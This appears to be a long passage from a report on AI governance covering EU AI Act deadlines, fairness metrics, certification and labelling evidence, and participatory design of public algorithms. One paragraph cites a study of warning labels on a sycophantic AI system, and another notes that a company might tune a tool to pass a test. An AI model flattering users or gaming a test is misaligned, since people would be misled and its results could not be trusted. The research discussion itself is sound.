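The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and appointing national authorities.

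The triage tool belongs to both groups. The amendments specify which procedure it follows but not which date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one. A tool on sale by the relevant date needs no assessment until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. Some patients could therefore be triaged with an unassessed tool well after 2028.

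There may also be a shortage of assessors. Bodies that already assess medical devices can check the AI requirements for 18 months from July 2026, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That deadline is six months before the product rules take effect, so companies that apply late will depend on how many bodies have obtained the new designation by then. The medical device rules are changing too. In *New EU rules* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, welcomes a May 2026 regulation that makes notified bodies' procedures more uniform. A 2025 proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, would also change the AI Act's list of product laws.

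### Standards for processes and standards for outcomes

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) distinguishes process standards, which require certain procedures, from outcome standards, which require certain results. A process standard might require the triage company to review the risks to elderly patients before each release. An outcome standard might require the tool to recognise at least 95% of urgent patients over 80.

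An auditor can check the review from minutes and signatures, and the requirement still makes sense after the technology changes. But the company could hold every review and still release a tool that misses a third of those patients. The outcome standard would catch this failure, though the company might tune the tool to the test, and a tool that reaches 95% in one hospital may not do so in another with different patients. Schiff adds that an outcome standard can leave companies unsure how to comply, while a process standard invites box-ticking.

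Many standards mix process and performance requirements, though often without numbers. According to Schiff, ISO/IEC documents on bias and robustness set expectations for performance but often don't give precise thresholds. The standard for DNA software shows the danger, because laboratories could meet it without setting a pass mark. If people can count a harm, such as missed emergencies, a standard should set a limit on it. Process requirements are still necessary for harms that no test anticipates.

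ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. Its certificate does not prove that a company meets the AI Act's quality management requirements, so the EU needed a separate standard for those. A draft of *prEN 18286* from ELOT, the Greek standards body, explained "quality" as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, which leaves a company less freedom to choose its own goals. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a planned companion standard, prEN 18285, that would list the types of evidence needed for each legal requirement.

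### How fairness becomes a requirement

A certifier can check a requirement like "the tool shall be fair" only if the standard specifies which error to count, which groups to compare, how to measure the error, how much of it to allow and how much evidence to require. For the triage tool, the requirement might become: "In each listed group, the tool shall rank no more than 5% of urgent patients as non-urgent, with 95% confidence." By the same calculation as for the fraud tool, the certifier would need at least 59 urgent patients from each group, even if the tool made no mistakes.

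The choice of measure is the most contentious. Suppose the tool flags patients as urgent or not, and urgent cases are twice as common in group A as in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent patients | 200 | 100 |
| Urgent patients flagged | 190 (95%) | 95 (95%) |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Share of flagged patients who are urgent | 190/270 = 70% | 95/185 = 51% |

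The tool misses urgent patients and raises false alarms equally often in both groups, so by those measures it is fair. But a flag is correct 70% of the time for group A and only about half the time for group B. Nurses who notice this might respond more slowly to flagged patients from group B, including the urgent ones. The company could raise the cut-off for group B until flags were correct equally often in both groups, but the tool would then miss more of that group's urgent patients. As long as urgent cases are more common in one group and the tool raises some false alarms, no setting can make all three rates equal.

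Limiting missed emergencies is a defensible choice between these ideas of fairness, but a patient who sees the certificate will not know that anyone made a choice. The audit will also miss disparities affecting groups that the standard does not list. If past doctors took some patients' pain less seriously and the "urgent" labels come from their records, a tool can pass by repeating their mistakes. The requirement does not cover whether patients can get an explanation or challenge their ranking. Schiff warns that attempts to standardise ideas such as fairness can gloss over political and social complexities. Without a checkable requirement, though, a hospital has no agreed point at which to reject the tool.

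Checking for bias also requires sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The amended AI Act lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The 2026 amendments extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a hospital could run its own check.

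### Whether experts should settle political questions

Under the AI Act, a standards body's committee could be what decides that missing 5% of urgent patients is acceptable. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver sees a democratic deficit in this. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write most of the standards that give detail to the Act's general requirements. If a provider follows an official standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Industry and technical experts dominate the committees, while civil-society groups and affected people take part unevenly, partly because participation takes time and money. Unver argues that this turns questions of justice into questions of technical feasibility.

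The usual defence of delegation is that legislators lack the time and expertise to write such details. Schiff, who shares many of Unver's worries, cites an analysis which found that more than 99% of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 delegated meaningful responsibility to agencies. But agencies are public bodies that answer to elected politicians, so this is weaker support for delegating to standards bodies, which Schiff describes as relatively opaque and sometimes captured by the interests they affect.

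Defenders can also point out that public authorities keep final control. The Act itself sets the requirements, and the Commission requests the standards and can adopt its own specifications if no standards are available. This answers much of the objection in principle, but the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and the standards bodies ran late. The EU then postponed the date that elected legislators had set for the law to apply, partly because the standards were missing.

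A company does not have to follow the standards, since it can show compliance in other ways. But it then loses the presumption of conformity, and a provider of biometric systems can also no longer assess itself. Most companies will therefore probably treat the standards as mandatory.

Unver accepts that standards make the law more certain and more consistent across borders, and would keep them if the process for setting them became more open and subject to democratic oversight. The objection is strongest where a standard sets an acceptable amount of harm or chooses which group bears more of the errors, and weak where it explains how to calculate a confidence interval. For the triage tool, a health ministry could consult patients and clinicians, publicly set a limit on the share of emergencies the tool may miss, and leave the standards body to specify how to measure that share.

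## Whether certificates and labels can be relied on

A hospital choosing between two triage tools cannot tell from a demonstration which one will miss fewer emergencies. The makers know more, but both makers will say their tool is safe. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. If buyers cannot recognise quality, they will not pay extra for it, so a company that spends more on careful testing may lose out to one that does not.

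Certification is a common remedy, and *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) argues for applying it to AI. Some qualities, which the paper calls "credence attributes", show up only as trends over many observations. One patient who waits too long proves little, but a certifier with thousands of cases can find out whether a triage tool misses more emergencies in one ethnic group than in another. Outsiders cannot observe other qualities, called "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly the company tested the tool before selling it, so somebody has to inspect the company from the inside. A company that can prove its quality through certification also has more reason to improve it.

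Cihon and colleagues also describe two ways in which certification fails. A certificate may be wrong because the tool does not meet the criteria, or accurate but useless because meeting the criteria does not achieve the scheme's purpose. To keep certificates accurate, they recommend repeated assessments by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence. Applicants that fail should also lose something, such as customers. Who applies can matter as much as how well the certifier tests, and makers of good products may not apply if the process is too burdensome.

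### When the wrong companies apply

Suppose 1,000 triage tools are on sale and 100 of them are bad. A certifier passes 90% of the good tools it examines and 45% of the bad ones. If every maker applies, the certifier passes 810 good tools and 45 bad ones, so 5.3% of certified tools are bad, compared with 10% of the whole market.

Now suppose certification is voluntary. Makers of good tools often already have a reputation and see little need for a certificate, so only 20% apply. Makers of bad tools have more to gain, and 60% apply. The certifier's test is the same as before.

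| | Good tools | Bad tools | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 162 | 27 | 14.3% |
| Applied and failed | 18 | 33 | 64.7% |
| Never applied | 720 | 40 | 5.3% |
| All uncertified tools | 738 | 73 | 9.0% |

A hospital that insisted on a certificate would now be more likely to buy a bad tool than one that avoided certified products. For a certificate to be a good sign, good tools must be more likely than bad ones to end up with it:

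(share of good makers who apply × pass rate) > (share of bad makers who apply × pass rate)

Here the left side is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 and the right side is 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. The certificate would be a good sign only if the certifier passed fewer than 30% of bad applicants.

### A privacy seal on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and charged them up to $7,999 a year for a seal to show visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised, whose software had tested about half a million popular sites. The software gave each web form a unique email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

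Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more of the tests. By his figures, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have the seal as a trustworthy one. Unless TRUSTe favored untrustworthy applicants or many sites became untrustworthy after certification, untrustworthy sites must have applied at least 2.2 times as often as trustworthy ones.

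TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding after he circulated it in draft, replying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had needed to make changes first. Neither point rebuts the finding. In the example above, the certificate is a bad sign even though the certifier fails 21% of its applicants.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site could send or what its downloads could contain. Edelman gave one certified site an email address and received 485 messages a week from many different senders. He argues that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever the rules behind it. If so, some of these certificates were accurate but useless to the people who relied on them.

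TRUSTe also rarely acted after certifying a site. Edelman cites a report of only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe decided that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. The share of untrustworthy members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then profit from because users were slow to notice the change.

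A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy. The stricter checks may have kept bad sites out, but with so few sites the difference from the average could be due to chance. The scheme was slow, and few sites wanted to go through its checks. It had issued just 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

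### What environmental certificates changed

ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their effect on the environment, is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Researchers have tried for two decades to establish whether certified firms pollute less. Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020) set out to pool the findings in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* because they were "scattered and inconclusive".

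Self-selection makes it hard to judge the effect of ISO 14001 certification, and may make it look more effective than it is. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (2021), which combines 20 years of studies, concludes that exporting encourages firms to adopt the standard. If exporters were already cleaner than other firms, certified firms would look better even if certification changed nothing.

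*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* uses data on factories in seven countries to model which ones choose to adopt an environmental management system, then allows for that choice when comparing their performance. Factories with any such system performed better, and those with ISO 14001 certificates improved in a wider range of areas. But the method corrects only for the reasons for adoption that the model captures. For example, an unusually committed manager might both seek a certificate and cut pollution, and if the model missed that commitment, the comparison would attribute the cut to the certificate.

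*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* follows, over 12 years, 66 Swedish manufacturers with a system based on the standard and 50 without one. It accounts for how much the firms were improving before they adopted the system. The two groups showed no statistically significant differences across six environmental areas, though with only 116 firms, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

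More recently, *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) found that wider adoption of ISO 14001 was associated with lower energy use per unit of output and lower greenhouse gas emissions. The study tries to separate the effects of certification from its causes by using past values of its variables, an approach that depends on assumptions about how those values influence the present.

Cihon and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this literature, citing studies in which certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and companies with those practices performed better. The Swedish study, a stricter test of whether adopting the standard changes a company, found no sign that it does. The effect remains uncertain because none of these researchers could assign certificates at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with new rules for auditors.

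A hospital choosing a supplier only needs certified companies to be better on average, even if certification didn't make them better. But a government that wants to require certificates needs certification itself to improve companies, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### How people respond to labels on AI

Most patients will never read an audit report, so some schemes offer a simple label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate imaginary AI systems before and after learning that the systems had earned a label. For high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnosis, average trust rose from 49 to 58 on a scale of 0 to 100. For low-stakes decisions, such as choosing music, it rose from 67 to 73. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so some people may have raised their ratings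 because they guessed what the researchers expected.

The label was real and had 35 criteria in four categories: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. In separate interviews, only two of 12 people thought the criteria for "fair user interaction" matched what they had understood by the phrase. Some interviewees noticed that the label did not cover a system's accuracy, and worried that it could encourage "blind trust".

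de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with comparison groups, and labels increased trust in all of them. The size of the effect varied a great deal. A label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust in a recruitment tool's competence by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale among 232 people, most of them young and well educated. Among 846 people chosen to represent the UK population, the same label added about 0.8 points.

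People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less than people who had seen no labels did. A small company with a good triage tool but no money for certification could therefore lose customers when its competitors get certified.

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but increased it among people who trusted the issuing institution. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about who should issue seals. Some wanted a central issuer, while others saw an advantage in having access to the certification method and checking a system themselves.

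In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and investment decisions. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. On average, people gave €51,700 to an AI adviser with no certificate, €54,500 to one certified by TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation) and €56,000 to one that had been mathematically verified. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, and trust did not rise either. Trust did change substantially when the researchers then told people whether the investment had made or lost money.

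The wording may explain part of the disagreement. Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, whereas de Almeida and colleagues told people that experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. A label may be less persuasive when people are told its limits, which is not a flaw if they would otherwise infer too much from it.

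These experiments cannot show whether people trust better systems more, because Scharowski's and de Almeida's teams used imaginary systems that were neither good nor bad. A label on a dangerous system would presumably have raised trust just as much. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, people in another experiment trusted certified systems about 11% more than uncertified ones before using them and were about 5% less vigilant. A nurse who checks a certified triage tool less carefully could miss errors that she would have caught in an uncertified one.

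*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could, in each round, do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or pass it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about the systems, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. When they could see each system's accuracy score, they mostly avoided the bad ones and performed much better, although the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

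More information did not always help. Participants who also saw a data-quality score had all the information they needed, and they avoided the bad systems. But they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. The experiment still suggests that a label should show a measured result, such as the share of emergencies a tool misses, and not just a logo. The scores in the experiment were accurate, and a real scheme would have to ensure that its scores were too.

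*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warning labels on a sycophantic AI system in an experiment with 2,610 people. The two stronger labels slightly reduced trust in the system but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. People's opinions about a label are therefore a poor substitute for evidence of what they do after seeing it.

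### The missing evidence on AI certificates

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether certified AI systems make fewer errors or do less harm than uncertified ones, or whether systems improve after certification. The schemes are young, and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A company that advertises a certificate as proof of better results is therefore making an unproven claim.

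Researchers could test the claim by running certified and uncertified triage tools on the same patient records and counting the missed emergencies. To separate the effect of certification from self-selection, they would also need to test the same tools before their makers applied for certification. The delay to the EU's rules gives them time to run those earlier tests.

### Rules that make a certificate more informative

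**Mandatory scope**, which requires every maker to apply, removes self-selection. In the example, it cuts the share of bad tools among certified ones from 14.3% to 5.3%. If hospitals could buy only certified tools, 55 of the 100 bad tools would leave the market, but so would 90 good ones that the certifier had wrongly failed. According to Cihon and colleagues, compliance is higher in mandatory schemes, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. Even under a mandate, 10% of certified tools would be bad if the certifier passed bad tools as often as good ones.

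**Publishing failures** helps when certification stays voluntary, because a hospital that sees only the list of certificates cannot tell which uncertified tools failed and which were never submitted. In the example, about 65% of the tools that failed are bad, compared with 5% of the tools that were never submitted. Publication would also make applying riskier for makers of bad tools. It would hurt the makers of the 18 good tools that failed, who would need a quick way to appeal. Edelman proposes that certifiers also publish complaints, or that a regulator collect them, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

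Random checks give the certifier another chance to find bad tools. If it retested all 189 certified tools in the voluntary example, with the same accuracy and independent errors, about 146 good tools and 12 bad ones would pass. The share of bad tools would fall from 14.3% to 7.7%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a second test usually misses some of the same problems as the first. Checking only a random sample costs less and still gives companies a reason to maintain standards after the first audit, if the certifier withdraws certificates from tools that fail.

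**Liability** would give certifiers a reason to take more care. TRUSTe's own terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and Edelman notes that it earned a fee only when it certified a site. He suggests holding certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they have not taken reasonable care, though similar claims against credit-rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results. Liable certifiers would probably charge more and might turn away unusual products. A patient harmed by a certified triage tool would also have to show that the certifier had been careless, since even a properly certified tool will miss some emergencies.

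## Planning and running a participatory design process

Auditors and certifiers usually examine a tool that somebody has already decided to build or buy. If claimants at the benefits office think that no score should ever stop a rent payment, they need to be able to say so before the office signs the contract, and their objection must be able to change the office's decision.

The organisers of a participatory process have to settle which decision is open, who takes part and when, how much power participants get, how to pay and inform them, how to resolve disagreements, and how the office must respond. *How much do participatory processes cost?*, a guide from the British charity Involve, recommends choosing the method last, because the organisers' preferred method may not suit the question.

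### Being consulted and sharing control

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation, published *Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Her cases came from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The examples in the table apply her rungs to the fraud tool.

| Group | Rung | What it might look like at the benefits office |
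|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation | Claimants sit on a powerless committee, which the office cites as support for the tool |
| | Therapy | The office sends claimants who complain to a budgeting class |
| Tokenism | Informing | A leaflet explains the tool after the purchase |
| | Consultation | A survey collects opinions that the office may ignore |
| | Placation | Two hand-picked claimants advise a board that keeps the final say |
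| Citizen power | Partnership | Claimants and managers negotiate rules that neither side can change alone |
| | Delegated power | Claimants hold most of the votes on whether and how to use the tool |
| | Citizen control | Claimants run the fraud checks and manage the budget |

Philadelphia reached partnership after community leaders threatened to organise a protest. The city had asked them to endorse a finished application for federal money, more than 400 pages long. After the threat, they got time to review it and rewrote the section on participation. Their organisation ended up with five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, partly to hire its own planners. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. Arnstein found that only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the programme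 shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry citizens had demanded it.

A higher rung is not always better. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification because officials want different things from one another, and so do citizens. She also took seriously the objections that community control can cost more and put new opportunists in charge. Other residents help pay for the benefits the fraud tool is meant to protect, so they have a fair claim to some say in it.

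*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels of participation. An organisation can *consult* people about their preferences, *include* them in discussing fixed options, *collaborate* with them on new options, or let them *own* the process by shaping the procedure as well as the outcome. A project can be at different levels on different questions, such as who takes part and what is open to discussion.

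Delgado and colleagues applied this scheme to 80 research papers on participatory AI projects. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing its inputs or cut-off. In 74 projects, the project leads chose most of the participants. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One practitioner said in an interview that by "participatory" they meant two hours.

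None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. The sample was unlikely to include projects whose participants rejected AI, because these would probably not have become papers about designing an AI system. Still, the interviewees confirmed that organisations often discussed with participants only how to use AI, not whether to use it.

### Which decision is open and who takes part

The benefits office should write down the open decision as a question that people can answer "no" to, such as "Should a score ever stop a payment and, if so, under what conditions?" The possible outcomes are to buy the tool, buy it with conditions, wait, or not buy it. Refusal is realistic only if the office has not yet signed a contract and has worked out the cost of an alternative, such as hiring more caseworkers.

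Participants can recommend delaying a system until specific conditions are met. The National Youth Council of Ireland's *AI Youth Juries Report* (2026) describes six juries with 48 young members in total. Their recommendations included keeping Ireland's moratorium on new data centres until safeguards on energy, water and waste heat were in place. Claimants could likewise reject the fraud tool until the vendor shows that it flags fewer than 1 in 100 honest claims.

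Organisers can work out who is affected by asking several people to draw the system as they know it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six people mapped the organisations around one public algorithm, starting from its entry in an official register. They added missing organisations and marked parts that the register did not explain. What they noticed depended on their role; staff from civil-society groups, for instance, asked about complaints channels. A map drawn only by an office's managers would probably miss people who are affected indirectly, such as a landlord waiting for rent.

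Drawing names at random keeps the office from picking its favourites, but it can miss a small group. If 2% of claimants are seasonal workers, a random panel of 24 has a 62% chance (0.98²⁴) of including none of them. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups or go to places where their members already meet. Involve's *How much do community conversations cost?* recommends the second approach for people officials seldom hear from, though these conversations usually produce insights rather than formal recommendations. A single worker picked by the office speaks only for herself, so a representative should also answer to the group. An advice centre that seasonal workers trust can do this by reporting back to them.

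All of this has to happen before the purchase. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026) draws on the food sovereignty movement in Detroit and argues that technology governance is often top-down and reactive, so marginalised communities have little power to address harms until after they occur.

### Power, pay and the duty to reply

Participants need to know beforehand which of their decisions will bind the office. The US Environmental Protection Agency writes that agencies using a citizen jury usually agree in advance to carry out its decision. An office that cannot promise this for the whole tool could let claimants veto one part of it, such as letting it stop payments before a caseworker has checked the case, and ask only for advice on the rest.

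Claimants should get a fee for their time and money for travel and childcare, and the office should check that the fee does not reduce their benefits. They also need to know their options. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers mostly asked for small playgrounds. They did not know that free health insurance was possible, and assumed that a modest request was more likely to succeed. An independent adviser chosen by the participants could tell claimants about alternatives that the vendor would not mention.

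Before the discussion starts, the group should also decide how to settle disagreements. A simple majority vote is quick, but most claimants have steady incomes and could accept a tool that mainly harms seasonal workers. The group could require agreement from the people at greatest risk, or set a limit on the tool's error rate for them that no majority can waive. It should record minority views, because the office may need them if the tool later fails.

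Finally, the office should answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, explain any refusal, and name the person responsible for each change it accepts. Large online platforms must already give their auditors a similar reply within a month. According to DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, people take part mainly because a public institution has committed to taking their recommendations into account. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". Replies can also be individual, as in *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for citizens' committees that share out budgets, where each member gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent his or her virtual budget.

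### Choosing a method

Surveys, especially online ones, reach many people cheaply, as *CoDesignAI* (2026) notes in its comparison of urban design methods. Workshops involve fewer people but explore their views in more depth. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes five two-hour online workshops with 35 people from civic groups, which helped to produce a catalogue of requirements for a new system.

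A citizens' jury hears evidence, deliberates and gives a verdict. Involve's *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* estimates that a jury of 12 to 30 people meeting for two to seven days costs £60,000 to £200,000. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports on a jury of 24 that spent four months on AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations, including a statutory regulator. Shared Future's *Climate Assemblies and Juries* (2024) describes a useful safeguard, a separate panel of interested parties that checks whether the process is balanced.

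Standing boards can follow a system for years. Involve's *How much does a citizen accountability or scrutiny panel cost?* describes a permanent council in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. Its 24 members, chosen by lottery, hold the region's parliament to account and decide where the region should involve citizens more deeply.

| Method | What it yields | What it costs | Main weakness |
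|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys | Experiences and opinions | Little per person | People answer the organiser's questions and cannot bargain |
| Co-design workshops | Requirements, sketches and prototypes | A few hours per person, plus facilitators | Developers may not be able to build the ideas, or may choose not to |
| Citizens' jury | A reasoned verdict on one question | £60,000 to £200,000 | Too small to represent a population, and it disbands afterwards |
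| Preference models | A rule that can rank thousands of cases | Several sessions per person, plus specialists | Cannot handle factors that nobody put into the model |
| Standing community board | Continuing scrutiny and, if it has the power, a veto | Pay and staff every year | Members may grow close to the organisation |

The benefits office could combine these methods. Interviews through advice centres would show how suspensions affect people, a jury could decide whether to buy the tool, and a board could oversee it afterwards. Preference models can help when an organisation has to make the same difficult trade-off every day, but they do not suit a single yes-or-no decision.

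### WeBuildAI, where models of people vote

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food with organisations such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers chose each recipient by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They often based the choice on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance.

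Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping the people involved settle that question. They recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. They paid $10 an hour. The work had six steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area a recipient serves, and the time since its last donation.
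2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose who should get the food. Software then found the weights (*w*) that best reproduced that person's choices, in a formula of the form score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a factor.
3. Participants who continued wrote their own scoring rules. Doing so changed some people's minds, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models.
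4. The 15 who completed every session compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the one the software had learned and five chose their own rules. For the eight who had left early, the researchers used the learned model.
5. For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.
6. A dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

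The voting rule is the Borda count. With *m* options, a voter's *k*th choice gets *m* − *k* points, and the option with the most points wins. Nearly all the participants wanted some groups to count for more than others. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose three pantries, A, B and C, could take a donation, and everyone within a group agrees:

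| Group | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46 votes) | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations (24) | C | B | A |
| Volunteers (19) | B | C | A |
| Donors (11) | B | A | C |

A = (46 × 2) + (11 × 1) = 103

B = (46 × 1) + (24 × 1) + (19 × 2) + (11 × 2) = 130

C = (24 × 2) + (19 × 1) = 67

If only first choices counted, A would win with the staff's 46 votes. Under the Borda count, the food goes to B, which no group ranks last.

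The weights still favour the organisation. Each of the three staff members has about 15 votes, compared with three for each person from a recipient organisation. Participants justified this by saying that the staff know the whole operation, and even the donors thought donors should count least. The people who eat the food had no vote and were represented by staff at the recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues left them out because they usually don't know where the food comes from and the non-profit had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attributed to relying on volunteers.

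The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on a scale where 0 means every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means one recipient gets them all. The share going to the less-favoured half of recipients rose from about 5% to 20%. Food also went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. This was a simulation, so it could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. It also does not show that participation caused the improvement, since engineers might have done as well by choosing sensible weights.

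Participants said that the process made both the algorithm and the non-profit seem fairer, and eight came to view the non-profit more favourably. The staff learned that the volunteers' models varied widely, whereas they had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, although she still called the algorithm fair. A donor considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but that gives little assurance to people who have not met them.

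The participants directly controlled how the algorithm ranked recipients. They did not decide whether to have an algorithm, and the researchers chose the final factors. A benefits office that copied only the voting stage could therefore give claimants real influence over the order in which caseworkers check claims, but no say in whether claimants are scored at all.

### Taking part from the first idea to retirement

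*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes involving citizens in five phases. The questions in the table apply this model to the fraud tool.

| Phase | What citizens and experts do together | A question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Co-framing | Define the problem, list the risks and plan the participation | Is fraud the problem, or do the forms confuse people? |
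| Co-design | Choose the data, the kind of model and the interface | Should the tool see housing records? |
| Co-implementation | Review data summaries and error reports during development | Do the reports show errors for seasonal workers separately? |
| Co-deployment | Test the system, assign responsibility for harm and set up appeals | Who restores a wrongly stopped payment, and how quickly? |
| Co-maintenance | Audit the system and recommend updates, suspension or closure | What error rate should make the office switch it off? |

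The model includes veto rights for communities and a budget for childcare and travel, but nobody has tested it. Mushkani and colleagues developed it from a literature review and four workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part. They did not examine how a community veto would work alongside an organisation's own lines of accountability. If the law requires the council to check for fraud, the council and the claimants need to agree beforehand on what happens after a veto.

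*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden et al., 2026) describes some of the practical difficulties that arose in three workshops on AI agents, with 8, 6 and 43 people. In the first two, members of the public, including a priest and several retirees, completed stories and built models of imaginary agents from materials such as Lego. In the third, officials, industry experts and others judged whether such agents were feasible.

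Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more perspectives, but the people who had invented the agents never heard the experts discuss them. Schneiders and colleagues now favour keeping the same people throughout. They also found that experts and the public did not share a vocabulary. A short introduction to AI helped, though it risked steering people towards the researchers' views. Finally, they found that somebody has to turn imaginative ideas into something developers can build. The first two workshops produced 14 models, and the researchers recommend feasibility studies and prototypes, with feedback at each stage. At the benefits office, a claimant's request that the tool "understand seasonal work" might become a rule that it compares incomes over a year instead of a month.

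### Signs of a process going wrong

Outsiders can often spot a failing process before it ends, and Arnstein's cases from the 1960s include most of the signs.

- **People enter late.** In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that a meeting about an already written funding proposal was "participation in planning". They then asked for a show of hands on such questions as who wanted a health clinic.
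- **Participants work for nothing.** Some residents went to three to five meetings a week, and most did not know that they could claim for babysitting and transport. An unpaid process tends to lose the people with the least time and money.
- **The organisation picks the spokespeople.** Officials placed a few "worthy" poor people on boards where the established members could outvote them. A useful test is whether the community can replace its own representatives.
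- **Nobody replies in writing.** Officials may instead report how many people came to a meeting or answered a questionnaire. A claimant who asked for a caseworker to check every suspension cannot tell from an attendance figure whether the office agreed, refused or never read her request.

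## What participation has changed in practice

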